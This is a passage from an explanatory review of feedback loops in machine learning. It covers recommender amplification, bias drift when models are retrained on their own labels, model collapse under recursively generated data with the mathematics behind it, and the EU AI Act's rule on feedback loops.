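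Huszár and colleagues used a chronological feed as their baseline, Hosseinmardi and colleagues used people's own viewing, and Epstein and colleagues used people's stated values. The findings of amplification on Twitter and moderation on YouTube therefore don't contradict each other, even setting aside the differences between the platforms. A recommender trained to predict clicks could match a person's past behavior perfectly by showing 40% angry posts, even if the person wants only 10%.

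### Why simulations and field studies disagree

The simulations consistently find that the loop narrows what people choose, while the field studies find effects that are small, mixed or limited to certain users. Part of the difference comes from how the simulations represent people. Simulated users choose mainly from what the recommender offers, and in Mansoury and colleagues' version they can't act on their tastes at all. Real users also search, subscribe to channels and follow links from other sites, which adds data that the recommender didn't cause. Residents' crime reports limited the policing loop in a similar way. Platforms also constantly receive new posts and videos, and a supply of new items was one of the remedies in Jiang and colleagues' simulation.

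The simulations track popularity and similarity between users, whereas most of the field studies track political content or opinions. A feedback loop could make everyone watch the same few hundred videos without changing anyone's politics. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did check popularity on YouTube and found no consistent effect in either direction, which is some evidence against the simulations. But their bots watched only 60 videos after their paths separated, while YouTube's system kept learning from everyone else.

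None of these field studies measured the whole loop, because changing one person's feed, for 23 minutes or for seven weeks, doesn't change the data on which the platform trains its recommender. If the recommender has given a video an undeserved lead across the whole platform, people in both groups will see it more often, and comparing them will miss much of the effect. The Los Angeles policing trial had the same problem, because both methods drew on one set of crime records. To measure the whole loop, a platform would have to divide its users into separate communities, train a recommender on each community's data alone, and compare communities with different amounts of random exposure over many rounds of retraining.

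## Retraining on a model's own labels

Researchers can study a whole feedback loop in the laboratory, where they control what enters the training data in each round. Taori and Hashimoto did this with a procedure based on photo tagging, in which the model labels some of the new photographs but doesn't influence which ones arrive. In a recommender system, by contrast, the model influences which items people see, and people supply all the clicks.

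A developer trains the first model on human-labeled examples. In each later round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k more. The developer adds both sets to the existing data and trains the next model on all of it. To track a pattern, Taori and Hashimoto choose a statistic, such as the share of photographs labeled "nurse". They measure amplification as the difference between the statistic's value in the current model's labels and its value in the original human labels.

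### A limit on the drift

How far the loop can drift depends on how much each round of training distorts the statistic. A training method is consistently calibrated, with error δ, if the statistic in its models' output is on average within δ of its value in their training data. This must hold for every possible labeling of the inputs, because the labels change as the loop runs. A method can meet this condition even if the training data are wrong, unlike calibration in medical prediction, which requires predictions to match actual outcomes.

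Taori and Hashimoto proved that if δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the average amplification over many runs never exceeds

((m + k)/m)·δ

The photo-tagging equation explains why. Suppose the collected labels are b points away from the original human labels. A model trained on them is at most b + δ points away. In the next batch, the m human labels have no deviation and the k model labels deviate by up to b + δ. The dataset stops drifting when the new batch deviates by the same amount as the old data:

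b = k(b + δ)/(m + k)

Solving this gives b = (k/m)·δ, and the next model adds its own error of δ, for a total of ((m + k)/m)·δ. The loop gain is k/(m + k), the model's share of the new labels. The total approaches 2δ if the model supplies half of the labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%. If people supply none, the total grows without limit.

Keeping the old data slows the drift but doesn't change its limit. If the model labels 80% of the new data, then under the full formula the deviation can reach only about 2.5δ by the time the dataset has grown tenfold.

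### Dogs and cooks

The first experiment used small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. The classifier started with 50,000 pictures and received 5,000 more in each of 90 rounds. The share of pictures it predicted as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labeled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labeled half of them.

This classifier always gives its top answer, but the effect is much smaller than the doctor-and-nurse example might suggest because most of these pictures clearly show what they contain. The classifier may also behave somewhat like a sampler, as some classifiers that fit their training labels exactly seem to do. For example, suppose a classifier copies the label of the most similar training picture. If 30% of the training pictures of some ambiguous kind are labeled "dog", it will label about 30% of new pictures of that kind "dog".

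The classifier also became more accurate during the experiment, by 1.6 points with 80% model labels and 2.4 points with 50%. Most of the model's labels were correct, so later models gained more accuracy from the extra data than they lost from the wrong labels. This kind of bias can grow even as mistakes become rarer, if the remaining mistakes no longer cancel out. Suppose 500 of 1,000 pictures show dogs. An early model misses 45 dogs and mistakes 45 other pictures for dogs, so it is 91% accurate and labels exactly half the pictures "dog". A later model misses 30 dogs and mistakes 40 other pictures for dogs. It is 93% accurate but labels 51% of the pictures "dog", so a developer who checked only accuracy would see an improvement and miss the bias.

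The drift stayed well below the theoretical limit because δ shrank as the dataset grew. When Taori and Hashimoto trained each model on a random sample no larger than the original dataset, the bias grew more and came closer to the limit.

The second experiment used imSitu, a dataset of activity photographs in which Zhao and colleagues had found that a model exaggerated women's share of cooking. Taori and Hashimoto selected the activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the people, with an average of 70%. The first model predicted women 90% of the time, so δ was already about 20 points. The limit was therefore useless, because it allowed a share of 110% even when half the labels came from people. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women 97% of the time when 80% of the labels came from models, and 95% of the time when half did.

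Most of this distortion was present before the data included any model-labeled photographs. Feedback added at most 7 points to the original 20, though it could not have added more than 10. In activities where women made up 20% to 40% of the people, the predictions shifted the other way, to less than 10% women. Combining both kinds of activity in one statistic could have hidden the change, because the shifts would partly cancel out.

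### Quotation marks

In the third experiment, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences from the web. Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned it on 20,000 human examples, then added 1,000 human and 4,000 model completions per round. They compared two ways of generating text, beam search and nucleus sampling. Beam search keeps the ten most probable partial texts at each step and outputs the best one at the end, which approximates always giving the most likely answer. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the most probable tokens that together have 90% of the probability.

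They measured the share of completions that an automatic classifier labeled toxic. They also counted quotation marks, because repetitive completions often contained long strings of them.

| | People's text | First model | After 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks per completion, sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per completion, beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Toxic completions, sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
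| Toxic completions, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |

Toxicity under beam search fell because the first model was already less toxic than the human text, and feedback lowered it further. Later models had more data and matched the human text more closely, which limited the fall. The published version of the paper adds that the same mathematics applies to a training method that reliably reduces a bias. Its corrections would also enter the data, and feedback would strengthen them.

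Taori and Hashimoto then stabilized beam search by overfitting the model, which developers normally try to avoid. They trained it five times as long, until it had nearly memorized its training set. A model that hasn't memorized its examples tends to give many prompts the same generic completion. The variety of the overfitted model's top answers was closer to that of the completions it had learned, much as the nearest-neighbor classifier reproduces the mix of labels. After 13 rounds, it produced 0.8 quotation marks per completion instead of 5.7.

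The overfitted model was worse in other ways. Its completions matched the prompts less well, and 25% of its five-token sequences came straight from the training data, compared with 11% for ordinary beam search and 2% for sampling. Another remedy was to discard the 20% of model completions with the lowest confidence. This also greatly reduced repetition, but it left toxicity 12 points below the human level, compared with 6 points for overfitting.

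### Where the limit failed

Repetition under beam search exceeded the limit for round 13. The first model was 2.4 quotation marks above the human average, and under the full formula the limit by round 13 is about twice that, or 4.7. The last model was 5.6 above the average. This was still below the eventual limit of 12, but the drift was faster than the formula predicted.

The likely reason is that Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model alone, whereas the theorem requires a δ that holds for any labels the loop might produce. The required δ can be much larger. In the health-care photographs, for example, a model that always gives the top answer adds 33 points when two thirds of the women are nurses, but would add 49 points if 51% were. Beam search may similarly have exaggerated repetition more once the data became repetitive. A developer who tests only the first model can therefore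 estimate the limit but can't guarantee it.

Results also exceeded the limit in a version of the picture experiment where dogs were only twice as common as each other category. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to the average over many runs, because random differences between runs were large compared with such a small drift.

### Fixed inputs and a steady supply of people

The theorem and all three experiments assume that the inputs always come from the same distribution. This is reasonable for photo tagging, where a tag is unlikely to affect which photographs people take. The assumption doesn't hold for recommender systems or police patrols, so the limit doesn't apply there.

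The limit also holds only if people supply a constant share of the new labels, and Taori and Hashimoto note that this share could fall quickly after the release of a product such as ChatGPT. The limit is 2δ when the model supplies 50% of the new labels, 5δ at 80%, and 20δ at 95%. The procedure also leaves out people's choice of which model outputs to post.

Finally, the 2δ limit holds only if the human labels keep following their original distribution. In the faces experiment, Glickman and Sharot found that people adopted about two fifths of the network's bias. If people supply half of the labels and adopt the same share of the model's deviation, the loop gain is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.7, and the limit rises from 2δ to 3.3δ. Counting the labels that people typed would then underestimate the model's influence.

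### Chains without human labels

Later experiments removed the human labels altogether. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of classifiers, each using only labels produced by the previous one. The pictures all came from the same unchanged image generator, so the input distribution stayed fixed.

Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations on two sets of digits artificially colored to stand in for social groups. The classifiers' treatment of the two groups also became less equal. On the harder set, the difference in how often the groups got the favorable label grew by about 20 percentage points, as did the difference in their error rates. Accuracy rose in Taori and Hashimoto's image experiment, but their models kept all the old data and also received new human labels, and the comparison doesn't show how much each of these helped.

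The results for photographs of faces are weaker evidence. A gender classifier's accuracy fell to chance within ten generations, but it had started at only 57%. On a second set of faces, accuracy was close to chance from the start because the image generator had misrepresented the original data.

A developer could easily miss the decline. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was nearly 100% and the difference in error rates was close to zero. The decline was visible only when they tested against the original labels. Replacing half of the training data with real data greatly slowed the decline.

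Wyllie and colleagues also tried to use the loop to reduce inequality. They selected training examples to represent every combination of group and label as equally as possible. This made the classifiers treat groups more equally on three of the four datasets. It didn't help on the fourth, a set of faces, because the generator produced too few usable pictures of people who weren't white. The selection also had less effect when half of the data were real, because the classifiers' labels then influenced the next generation less.

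### Bias and slant in language models

A language model can also be retrained on whole documents it wrote, rather than on labels. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 repeatedly on its own output and found that its text leaned further to the political right with each generation. They tested three remedies, including overfitting, but the slant kept growing even when the remedies reduced the general loss of quality known as model collapse. The two problems also involved different sets of neurons. Overfitting had worked against repeated quotation marks, so a remedy that works for one pattern may not work for others.

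In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied gender and occupation in a newer model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on about 28,000 professional biographies, then five more times on biographies it had generated. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, and in another it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples. They tested the model on new human biographies by having it pick between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap in the table combines the differences in accuracy between men and women across 28 professions. The knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a general test where guessing gets 25%.

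| Round | Gender gap, continued biographies | Knowledge | Gender gap, whole biographies | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of decline appear. The first round supports this, especially for continued biographies, where the gap rose while general knowledge hardly changed. But the gap for continued biographies grew most in round 4, when general knowledge had already fallen by about 8 points. With whole biographies, the gap nearly returned to its starting level as the model lost its general knowledge.

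Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, improved throughout. The improvement is less reassuring than it sounds because Proskurina and colleagues calculated perplexity on each round's training data, which from the first round on was the model's own increasingly predictable writing.

The strongest evidence against routine amplification comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about people, by training them on a small set of examples. They then trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. The trait usually stayed the same or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. Amplification was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when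 the original set had 24 examples but faded when it had 26. When a trait did grow stronger, the text usually became less coherent, and one model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

These results fit the idea that sampling roughly preserves the proportions in the training data. If so, even a loop without people may not drift in a consistent direction. But Roe and colleagues counted only increases of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, so they would have missed a slow drift.

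Roe and colleagues found a different pattern in preference training. They repeatedly trained a model to prefer the latest version's replies to the original model's, which rewards whatever distinguishes the two. The trait often kept growing until it became extreme when each round continued from the previous model, but it mostly didn't grow when each round restarted from the original. Restarting may therefore be a useful precaution in preference training, but it doesn't prevent amplification in general. Proskurina and colleagues found that the gender gap also grew in versions of their experiment that restarted each round.

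## Model collapse when generated data replaces human data

When Roe and colleagues trained models on one another's writing, most traits stayed the same or faded. Losing a trait like superstition may not matter, but rare diseases, minority dialects and uncommon kinds of faces can disappear from models' output in the same way. Model collapse is the progressive loss of rare cases and accuracy over generations of generative models. It can begin even if every model learns its training data perfectly and samples in the right proportions.

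### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a collection of 1,000 medical reports contains one about a rare disease. A model learns the exact proportions and writes 1,000 new reports, so each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being about the disease. The chance that none of the new reports covers the disease is 0.999^1000, or roughly 37%. If that happens and the next model trains only on the new reports, it can't learn that the disease exists. A larger collection wouldn't help if the disease still appeared only once. With one report in a million and a million new reports, the chance of losing the disease in the first round is still about 37%.

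Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that under these ideal conditions every chain of models eventually produces only one kind of example. Each kind's chance of taking over equals its original share. The rare disease would therefore take over in one chain out of 1,000 and disappear from the other 999, which keeps its average share across all the chains at 0.1%.

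Overall variety also declines at a simple rate. Each new report in effect copies the topic of a randomly chosen old one. If there are M old reports, two new ones copy the same old report with probability 1/M, in which case their topics match. The chance that two reports differ in topic is therefore multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/M each generation.

### A shrinking bell curve

The same factor appears when the data are numbers that follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Suppose each generation draws n numbers from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the old data. The standard fit, called maximum likelihood, puts the center at the numbers' average x̄ and sets the variance to

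σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)²

This is slightly too small on average. The numbers' squared distance from the true center averages σ², but the formula measures from x̄, which lies closer to them. The squared distance between x̄ and the true center averages σ²/n, and this is the amount that goes missing:

average of σ̂² = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)·σ²

The next generation starts from the smaller variance and loses the same fraction again, so after t generations the average variance is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original. After 100 generations, about 37% remains if n = 100, and 99% remains if n = 10,000.

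The loss is greatest among extreme values. In the original data, 4.6% of the numbers lie more than two standard deviations from the center. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the center stays the same, only about 0.1% lie that far out.

The center moves too, because each generation's average misses the previous center slightly. After 100 generations, the center's squared distance from its starting point equals, on average, the missing 63% of the variance. A hundred separate chains would produce narrow curves around different centers, and their combined numbers would be about as spread out as the original data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that when models keep their old data, the average variance they lose still equals the variance of the estimated center.

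Statisticians usually correct the shrinkage by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. Shumailov and colleagues proved that this doesn't prevent collapse. With the correction, the average variance over many chains stays constant, but the variance in any one chain still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. Factors of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, average 1 but together reduce the variance to 0.75 of its original value. With n = 100, a typical chain keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, while a few chains with much larger variance keep the average constant.

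### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues made the idea widely known with an experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which improved its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens that follow each block, and trained the next model on the generated text. They repeated this for several generations, in five separate runs.

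By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some text that the first model would almost never have produced. Shumailov and colleagues describe the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, the loss was minor. They also trained those models for twice as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original articles.

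Finite samples and the use of beam search to generate text both contributed to the decline. Beam search favors the most likely text and, in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, greatly increased repetition. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, point out that with such a method even a perfect model would produce too much common text. Shumailov and colleagues tried penalizing repeated phrases, but this doubled the perplexity.

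### Keeping the old data

In the main version of that experiment, generated text completely replaced the original articles, but old web pages don't disappear when a company releases a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing data with accumulating it. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new set alone or on the original stories and all the generated sets so far.

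The table shows the smallest model's loss on original stories, which was 1.82 for the first generation. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a typical probability of 16%, and a loss of 2.39 to 9%.

| Training data for each new model | Loss in generation 4 |
|---|---|
| Original stories and all generated stories | 1.74 |
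| Generated stories only, in growing numbers | 2.18 |
| Latest generated stories only | 2.39 |
| Latest generated stories only, written at low temperature | 5.82 |

By generation 10, the loss in the last two rows had reached 2.91 and 9.85. Low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, so this comparison shows how much the method of generating text can speed up the decline. The second row shows that more data slows the decline but can't make up for discarding the original data.

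The improvement to 1.74 doesn't mean that the generated stories were as useful as new original ones. When the first model was trained on a fifth of the data, its loss was 2.56. Accumulating three generated sets lowered the loss to 2.28, but training three times on the same original stories, without any generated ones, lowered it to 1.99. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written the original stories.

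Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the results with a linear regression that has d inputs. Each generation adds T examples, whose labels come from the latest model plus random noise of variance σ². The first model's average squared error is

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds another E, so the error after n generations is nE. If the batches accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise then shifts the model by 1/i as much, which adds only 1/i² as much squared error:

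error = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

| Error as a multiple of E | 1 generation | 10 generations | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Replace the data with ever larger sets | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Keep all the data | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

After 100 generations, the original examples make up 1% of the accumulated data, yet the error is less than twice its initial value.

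Accumulation worked less well for pictures. Image generators trained on photographs of faces still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement. The faces they generated still differed in main features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The models could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

Training on all the accumulated data also takes more compute with each generation. Kazdan and colleagues studied a compromise in which data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed-size sample. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the error appears to level off in this case too, but nobody had proved that it must.

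### Random losses and a steady push

Accumulation limits the error in the regression example because the errors are random. One batch may push the model up and the next may push it down, so they partly cancel. If every generation instead errs by δ in the same direction, the i-th generation adds δ/i to the deviation, and after n generations the total is

δ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This sum has no upper limit. It reaches 5.2δ after 100 generations, while the typical size of a random error would grow only 1.28-fold. Taori and Hashimoto's limit on drift also disappears when people supply no new labels.

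Losing rare cases is a different problem from strengthening a particular association. Suppose men make up 12% of the nurses in a collection of biographies, and a chain of models trains on its own output. If the models only sample, without favoring either gender, the nurses will eventually all be women in 88% of chains and all be men in the other 12%. If the models consistently favor the more common gender, men will disappear in nearly all chains. A developer who saw men disappear in a single chain couldn't tell which had happened, but running several chains would help. Larger samples would slow the random loss but wouldn't stop the loss caused by a consistent preference. The two problems can occur together, and Wang and colleagues found that remedies for collapse in GPT-2 didn't stop its political slant from growing.

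### When keeping the old data isn't enough

Generated data can also stop a model from improving without making it worse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result by Dohmatob and colleagues called strong model collapse, in which a small fraction of synthetic data keeps a larger dataset from improving the model further. *Context Collapse* gives the fraction as 0.1%, while Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues give it as 1%.

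A simple average shows how so little data can matter. Suppose 1% of the heights in a dataset are 10 centimeters too large. The average will be 0.1 centimeters too large, whether the dataset has a thousand people or a billion. If the standard deviation is 7 centimeters, random error falls to the same size at about 5,000 people, and collecting more data after that brings little benefit. An error of 0.1 centimeters may be too small to call a collapse.

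Mathematical guarantees for accumulation also have conditions. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that repeated maximum-likelihood fitting can stay accurate when data accumulate, but Turgeman and Tirer note that the proof covers only a limited number of generations for a given sample size. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, add that the proof requires the statistical model to be well behaved.

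Zhang and Chen study a failure that happens before the final model is trained. Researchers with thousands of possible inputs, such as the activity of different genes, often keep only those most strongly related to the outcome. If an earlier model supplied the outcomes, a relevant gene can rank below an irrelevant one and be dropped, and later models then cannot use it. In a dataset with 4,088 gene measurements for 71 samples, repeated relabeling changed the selected genes and made predictions worse under all three ranking methods tested. Accumulating data helps only if the relevant genes still rank higher under the combined labels, because once the order has reversed, more data reinforces the wrong ranking.

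Models learn from other companies' models as well as from their own predecessors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) represents this as a network. A model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source of data. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that produced the data learns only from stable sources.

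### How little human data is enough

Turgeman and Tirer, in a paper from November 2026, ask what happens if each new batch mixes human and generated data that nobody can tell apart. They study bell curves again, and the models keep all the earlier data. Let r_t be the human share of batch t, and w_t the batch's share of all the data collected so far. They proved that the fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if

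Σ r_t·w_t = ∞

Each term is the amount of new human data in a batch relative to everything already collected. If the batches are the same size, w_t is roughly 1/t.

| Human share of batch t | Share in batch 10,000 | Sum | Does the error go to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 1% | infinite | yes |
| 1/ln(t + 2) | 11% | infinite | yes |
| 1/√t | 1% | finite | no |

The first and last rows have the same human share in batch 10,000, but the share keeps falling fast enough to prevent convergence only in the last row. The total amount of human data in that row still grows without limit, but the whole collection grows much faster, so the human data arrives too late to correct it.

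Convergence can be extremely slow, however. When generated data make up less than half of each batch, halving the squared error of the estimated center takes about twice as much data, the same as with human data alone. At 90% generated data it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about 10^15 times as much. When most of the data are generated, the error also rises at first, by 25% in a simulation with a 90% share. For a collection of a million examples that is 90% to 95% generated, a perfect detector of generated data would increase the equivalent number of human examples about 1,000-fold.

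The proof covers only bell curves, but Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on small photographs, using different mixtures of real and generated images. Whenever the new batches contained some real photographs, later models produced better pictures than the first model. When the batches contained none, later models never improved on the first, though they didn't keep getting worse. When the share of generated images was high, improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict.

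Fresh data also help when developers discard the old data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies image generators that train each round on a fraction f of new real data and a fraction 1 − f of the latest model's output. For small errors, the contribution of an error made m generations ago to the total squared error is multiplied by (1 − f)^(2m). The loop gain is 1 − f, as in the photo-tagging example. With 10% fresh data, 12% of an error's original contribution remains after ten generations. With 50%, about a millionth remains. Each generation also adds new errors, so the total can't reach zero unless those new errors fall to zero.

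### Eight meanings of collapse

Turgeman and Tirer consider a model collapsed if its error never reaches zero, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it collapsed only if its error keeps growing. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. Three concern error on real data: a catastrophic increase, any increase, or an increase without limit. The other five are shrinking variance, a change in how performance improves with more data, the loss or merging of whole groups of examples, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of examples unlike any in the original data.

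The same result can therefore count as collapse in one paper but not in another:

| Result | Collapse if the word means | Not collapse if the word means |
|---|---|---|
| An image generator's error doubles by the fifth round, then levels off | Any increase in error | Error that grows without limit |
| OPT-125m's perplexity rises, then levels off, and strange text appears | Output unlike the original data | Error that grows without limit |
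| A bell curve fitted to accumulated data, with no new human data, stays slightly wrong | Error that never reaches zero | Error that grows without limit |

Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret the first row. Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, concluded that keeping the original pictures only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that keeping them avoids collapse.

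Schaeffer and colleagues say that the OPT-125m result in the second row also doesn't show a loss of rare cases. That is debatable, because Shumailov and colleagues found that the output concentrated on text to which the first model assigned high probability. The criticism of the bell-curve theorem is stronger, because with the corrected variance, the average error grows without limit as the center wanders ever further away. Rare values are lost at the same time, but their loss doesn't cause the error to grow.

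*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against definitions based on average error, because a developer can afford to train only one chain of large models. It defines collapse as a probability approaching 1 that a single chain ends up at least some fixed distance from the truth. In the corrected bell curve example, the average variance shows no sign of collapse even though nearly every individual chain is narrowing.

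A definition of model collapse can also leave out how long it takes. In the medical reports example, the expected number of generations before only one topic remains is proportional to the number of reports times the entropy, a measure of how varied the topics are. Schaeffer and colleagues apply this to the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text and conclude that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But total collapse is the last stage, and a fact that appears once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation, however large the dataset. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect rare cases to be lost, though they say it's unclear how many or how quickly.

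In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), Shi, Wu and colleagues repeatedly trained image generators on the generators' own output, starting with 32,768 photographs. The early models produced new images, but within several rounds the models could only copy their training pictures. The generated pictures formed many tight clusters, but their overall spread had hardly changed, so measuring the variance would have missed most of the problem.

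### Choosing which outputs to keep

In the cases described so far, each model learned from whatever its predecessors produced. In practice, developers and users discard much of a model's output, and what they keep affects what later models learn.

If a program can verify the answers, developers can keep only the correct ones. As with rewards for correctness, this needn't change the proportions among the correct answers if the checker accepts them all equally often. Filtering can't bring back a method that the model has stopped using, and rare methods can still disappear by chance. Strict checking also discards data. In simulations of verified data for linear regression, *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) excluded five settings with the smallest thresholds from one comparison because at least one run had too few accepted examples to fit a model.

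A checker's mistakes can do more harm if they favor familiar answers. Suppose 1% of correct solutions use an unusual method, and the checker accepts 90% of the ordinary solutions but only 45% of the unusual ones. The unusual share then halves each round and falls to about 0.03% after five rounds, even if every accepted answer is correct.

Selection by taste has a similar effect, and it can turn a mild preference into near-uniformity. Suppose half of a model's stories are plain and half are ornate. The model writes stories in pairs, curators keep one from each pair, and the next model trains on those. When a pair contains one of each style, the curators choose the plain story 60% of the time. If x is the share of plain stories, the share in the next round is

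x² + 2x(1 − x) × 0.6

The first term covers pairs in which both stories are plain, and the second covers mixed pairs. The share of plain stories rises from 50% to 55%, then to 60% and 65%, and reaches 89% after ten rounds. It keeps rising because each round applies the curators' same preference to stories that earlier rounds have already selected. If people write half of the stories in every round and remain evenly divided between the styles, the share settles at 55%.

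Curators' preferences push the data in a consistent direction, so a larger sample doesn't prevent the shift. The shift improves the model if curators prefer clearer explanations, but makes it narrower if they prefer familiar ones. Curators can also select for variety, as Shi and colleagues did by choosing training pictures that differed more from one another. This slowed the model's shift toward copying its training data and improved the quality of the pictures it generated.

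### How much training data is generated

The practical risk depends on how much generated material enters the training data. Schaeffer and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Schaeffer and colleagues put this at a thousandth of all the words people produce. Neither number measures the generated share of a training set. Most human words are spoken or private, so the generated share of published text could be much higher than a thousandth, but many chatbot replies are also never published.

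Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues cite more direct evidence that LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images used to train many image generators, contains a measurable amount of synthetic material. They also cite projections that most new training data could be machine-generated by 2030. These projections cover only new data, and developers can keep what they collected earlier.

To imitate a gradual change, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues trained language models in six stages, during which the human share of the data fell from 100% to about 15%. They didn't reliably see collapse with fewer than six stages. The test was harsher than ordinary accumulation in one respect, because at each stage the latest model rewrote all the earlier text. To delay collapse, they ignored tokens during training that the model already gave a very high probability, since models give unusually high probabilities to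 text they generated themselves. By their measure, models could then train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

Developers also use generated data on purpose. Olmo 3 Think learned to reason from examples written by other models, and the children's stories in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment came from a dataset that researchers had generated to train small models. Such data can be useful because the developer chooses the model and the subject matter, which isn't possible with unlabeled text from the web.

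Schaeffer and colleagues say that web text datasets were growing and filters were improving. Meta, for example, trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and the third on 15 trillion. But quality filters can miss generated text, because much of it is well written. Turgeman and Tirer say that reliable detection remains unsolved, and Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that few developers use watermarks, hidden patterns that would make a model's output easier to recognize.

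Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the leading companies already have large collections of human text from before chatbots became common. These preserve the rare cases they contain, but they can't include a disease first described last year, or the slang of people who were children when the companies collected the text. Shumailov and colleagues therefore call for continued access to both the original sources and new human data.

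## What an amplification standard could measure

Researchers can choose their own definition of collapse or amplification, as long as they state it, but a regulator or buyer has to choose a measurement that applies to many systems. Existing rules mostly leave that choice to the companies they cover.

### What existing rules require

The most explicit rule on feedback loops is in *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, lending and policing but few chatbots or social media feeds. If such a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must design it to remove the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce that risk as far as possible. The developer must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. In the photo-tagging equation, this could mean lowering either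 the loop gain or the error that each round adds, or both, but the article sets no maximum for either. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if the developer replaces it once a year with a new model trained on data that the old one influenced.

The rule is part of the Act's provisions on robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds several shortcomings in these provisions and interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. But a feedback loop can increase bias without disrupting performance, as when Taori and Hashimoto's image classifier became more accurate while its bias grew.

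Developers don't have to comply yet. The duty was to start on August 2, 2026, but FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives a new date of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists. For AI built into products such as machinery and toys, the date is August 2, 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. It also exempts most systems already in use on the starting date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

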